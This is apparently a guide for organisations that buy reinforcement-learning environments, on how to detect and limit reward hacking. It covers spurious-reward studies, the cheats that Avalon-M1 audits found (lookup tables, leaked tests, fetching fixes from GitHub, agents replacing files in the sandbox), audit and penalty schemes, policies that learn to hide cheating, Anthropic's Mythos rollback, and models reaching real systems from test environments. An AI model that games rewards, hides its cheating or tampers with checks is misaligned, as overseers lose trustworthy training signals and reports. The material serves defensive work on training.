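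Researchers still disagree about the cause. In the current version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's cap on each update, which can favour outputs that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code that it couldn't run, and it was right 60.9 percent of the time when it did so and 28.0 percent otherwise. Training on useless rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65 to over 90 percent.

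*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from useless rewards to contamination of the model's original training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also concludes that the useless rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that updates on random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

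Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, one from slightly later in its original training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. Depending on which version had written the attempts, the later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9.

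In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23 percent. So training may bring out an ability the model already has, even if the reward gives no information about which answers are right.

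The accounting firm doesn't need to settle this debate, because it can make a second pilot run from the same starting model with coin-flip rewards. If the supplied reward function raises real success by 15 points and the coin flip raises it by 12, the function itself accounts for about three of those points. Results with random rewards vary a lot between runs, so the firm should repeat the comparison if its budget allows. Gupta and Joshi also recommend random-reward baselines, as well as tests on more than one model family and on benchmarks newer than the model.

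### What training found in audited environments

*Avalon-M1* gives an unusually detailed account of what a full run can uncover. General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments, most of them its own and many of the others open source. The company had audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories during the run.

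Every one to three days, the developers reviewed between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions. They looked for impossible events, such as a score that arrived after the attempt had ended, and for suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had actually produced. These reviews found the following defects, with some environments appearing in several rows:

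| Defect | Example | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback names the hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashed sessions | The system runs out of memory | 49 |
| Repeat submissions | The grader marks the same task again | 48 |
| Misgraded or broken tasks | The reference answer is wrong | 34 |
| Premature endings | Ungraded input ends the attempt | 24 |
| Clashes between agents | Two agents change the same file | 24 |
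| Blocked or hidden results | A safeguard rejects honest work | 23 |
| Constant answers | "Always fail" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be new calls an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The fix is still in the version history | 14 |
| Poor reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Model-grader failures | The judge gives no verdict | 11 |
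| Faulty task lists | Some prompts are empty | 3 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the expected outputs | 2 |

A buyer who trains a single agent will probably see somewhat fewer of these problems, because some came from agents working in teams, but a leaked answer would affect any buyer.

Judged by scores alone, cheating could look like excellent work. In one task, agents had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. To catch this trick, the environment also tested each compiler on altered copies of the programs, but only names and spacing had been changed, so the table still matched all 518 copies. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. In another task, printing "error" every time scored 75 percent as much as the best honest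 attempt, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

The developers had trouble with nearly all the open environments. SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests after each failed submission, and SWE-Gym left later fixes in the version history. After the developers removed such history from OpenSWE, another collection of coding tasks, one review found that agents had fetched the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Cutting off the network would have broken tasks that need to download software, so the developers wrote rules for which addresses each environment could reach.

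They also found the solution still present in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks released with Xiaomi's MiMo model. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had an attacking agent search the prepared environments for exploits, and developers repaired the environments until the agent could find no more. The released tasks may have differed from the ones Xiaomi screened, which is a good reason to test the copy one receives. Xiaomi also reviewed rollouts throughout its own training because it expected the policy to find shortcuts that the attacking agent had missed.

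### Where to spend a limited number of checks

A trainer often has a more reliable check than the reward function, such as a larger set of tests, but can't practically run it on every rollout. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which rollouts to check and what reward to give when a check finds reward hacking.

They recommend starting with the groups in which the fewest rollouts pass the ordinary grader, and checking every passing rollout in those groups. If a cheating rollout is the only one of 16 to pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.75. If 12 of the 16 pass, its advantage is only 0.56. Catching the first cheat therefore corrects a much stronger signal. (The study divides by the sample standard deviation, which makes these advantages slightly smaller than the formula in the earlier examples would.)

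Giving the cheat the same score as an honest failure isn't enough. Suppose a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*. The recommended reward for a caught cheat is

2*b* − *a*

which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. In their LeetCode experiment, a set of programming problems, a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught cheat received −2.5. If four rollouts in a group of 16 cheat and the other 12 fail, the ordinary rewards give the cheats an advantage of +1.68. Lowering the cheats' scores to 0.5 makes all the advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Lowering them to −2.5 gives the cheats −1.68, and training now discourages what it would have reinforced.

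The experiment started from a small model that already cheated in about 24 percent of its rollouts. Checking about a third of the passing rollouts, chosen from the groups with the fewest passes, and penalizing the cheats drove cheating to almost zero within about ten updates in all three runs. Choosing groups at random, with the same budget and penalty, left the model cheating in 36 to 52 percent of rollouts at the end of training, compared with 53 percent with no checks. The targeted method also needed about half as many checks, because the budget depended on the number of passing rollouts and cheating soon stopped adding to that number. Checking the groups with the fewest passes but scoring cheats like honest failures left cheating at 46 percent.

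Checking too few passing rollouts can fail altogether. When Li and colleagues checked 10 percent of them, cheating stayed above 40 percent, but checking 20 percent was enough to curb it. In a second environment, the method used 28 percent as many checks as checking every pass and came within about two points of the same accuracy. The evidence is limited to models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and 40 training updates, and the researchers assumed that the better check was always right. If it misses some kinds of cheating, the penalties will push the policy towards them.

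### Whether environments need to be flawless

If a trainer catches and penalises cheating often enough, it may be able to tolerate some exploitable environments. Suppose the trainer catches a cheat with probability *q* and then gives it a reward of *c*. Cheating has a higher expected reward than failing honestly whenever

*q* < (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *c*)

With the LeetCode rewards and a penalty of −2.5, the trainer has to catch at least half of the cheats to keep cheating from scoring better on average than failing honestly. If a caught cheat scores the same as an honest failure, the trainer has to catch every one. Random checks on a third of passing rollouts probably did so badly because a cheat still scored about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

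A high average detection rate isn't enough either. If the accounting firm catches 90 percent of cheating overall but only 10 percent of cheating on foreign invoices, the agent can learn to cheat on those. The firm would have to vary its checks and investigate repeated patterns, so that no recognisable kind of task is safe to cheat on.

A policy may also learn to hide its cheating. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), earlier work found that training with penalties for cheating can lead to either honesty or concealment. An agent that avoids cheating only because it gains nothing from it may start again after deployment, when the incentives change. Hacker-Opus, the model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments, behaved well mainly when it had nothing to gain from cheating.

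Detection and penalties can therefore make up for some missed flaws, but the trainer should still repair the ones it finds. The trainer also needs a measure that it doesn't use in training. If the firm starts using the accountants' verdicts to penalise the agent, the agent may learn to satisfy the accountants, and the firm will need another way to check the results.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

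Anthropic's account of its training shows how hard these checks are to keep up. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

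Returning to an earlier checkpoint was important because repairing a reward function doesn't undo what the policy has already learned from it. Anthropic could do this because it had saved a suitable checkpoint and noticed the problem within days. A trainer who noticed after six weeks would have to decide whether to discard far more training.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It reviewed them all automatically, but people had to decide what to do about each flag, and flaws accumulated faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a specification for rewards and environments, and asked the teams responsible for the environments to test and repair them.

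During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review, called re-certification, before Anthropic would use it in another training run. The 10 percent figure covers the whole mix, not only environments from outside vendors, so it doesn't show that bought environments are worse than a laboratory's own.

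The new process still missed some flaws. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A sensible rule would require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check a sample of them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised a related failure in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, away from the reward function, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide its thinking. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected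 two earlier models.

Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught this. If 8 percent of inputs are faulty, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one faulty input (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 0.9998), but the reader has to know what to look for. The same sample would have only about a 1 percent chance of including a fault that affects one input in 10,000. An automated test could check many more inputs by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes.

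Redwood acknowledges that its criticism relies partly on guesses about Anthropic's internal processes, and it also praises the company for disclosing the error. The lesson for buyers is to inspect what the training system sends to the reward function, because a grader that passed every test on clean examples can still receive the wrong text.

### Changes after approval

After approval, a supplier can still change the code or the judge model behind a remote endpoint. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that changing just how a checker extracts the final answer can move scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points.

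The trainer should approve a fixed version of the complete package, including the code, tests, reference answers, rubric, judge model and software libraries. It can identify each file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. In practice, any change to a file produces a different hash, so the trainer can detect changes by comparing hashes before every run.

The trainer has to calculate the hashes somewhere the agent can't reach. In *Avalon-M1*'s sandboxes, agents could replace almost any file, including the program that calculates the hash. The developers therefore had a server outside the sandbox compare the files and their modification times with a record made at setup, once before grading and again before giving credit.

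Hashes don't help with a remote endpoint, because the trainer can't confirm which code the supplier is running. The safest solution is for the supplier to hand over a fixed copy that the trainer, or a third party both sides trust, can run. If the supplier refuses, the trainer can keep rescoring the same known cases throughout the run. With 300 cases, the trainer has about a 95 percent chance of noticing a change that affects 1 percent of such cases. The trainer should also save every output it sends, with the date and the score returned.

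These records make it easier to test a new version. Suppose the accounting firm has 10,000 saved rollouts and the new version scores 150 of them differently. The accountants can read all 150 and decide which version was right. However, the saved rollouts come from an agent that trained on the old version, so they may not contain the outputs that the new one would wrongly reward. After any nontrivial change, the firm should repeat the search for exploits and run another pilot.

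Contracts can require vendors to help customers deal with defects discovered later. A commentary in the security publication SC Media proposes terms for companies that test AI models, and they would suit environment vendors too. The vendor would keep a dated record of the version and settings used in each run. It would tell customers about a serious defect in anything their runs had used, even if it found the defect while working for someone else. Customers could also ask the vendor to identify which of their past runs were affected.

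In the commentary's example from 2026, several customers of the testing company Irregular reported that AI models had reached real systems from its test environments, and Irregular traced the reports to a single faulty scenario. When several laboratories buy the same environment, one may likewise discover a fault that has already affected the others. If the accounting firm learns of such a fault and has kept dated records, it can identify which checkpoints were trained on the faulty scores and restart training from an earlier one.
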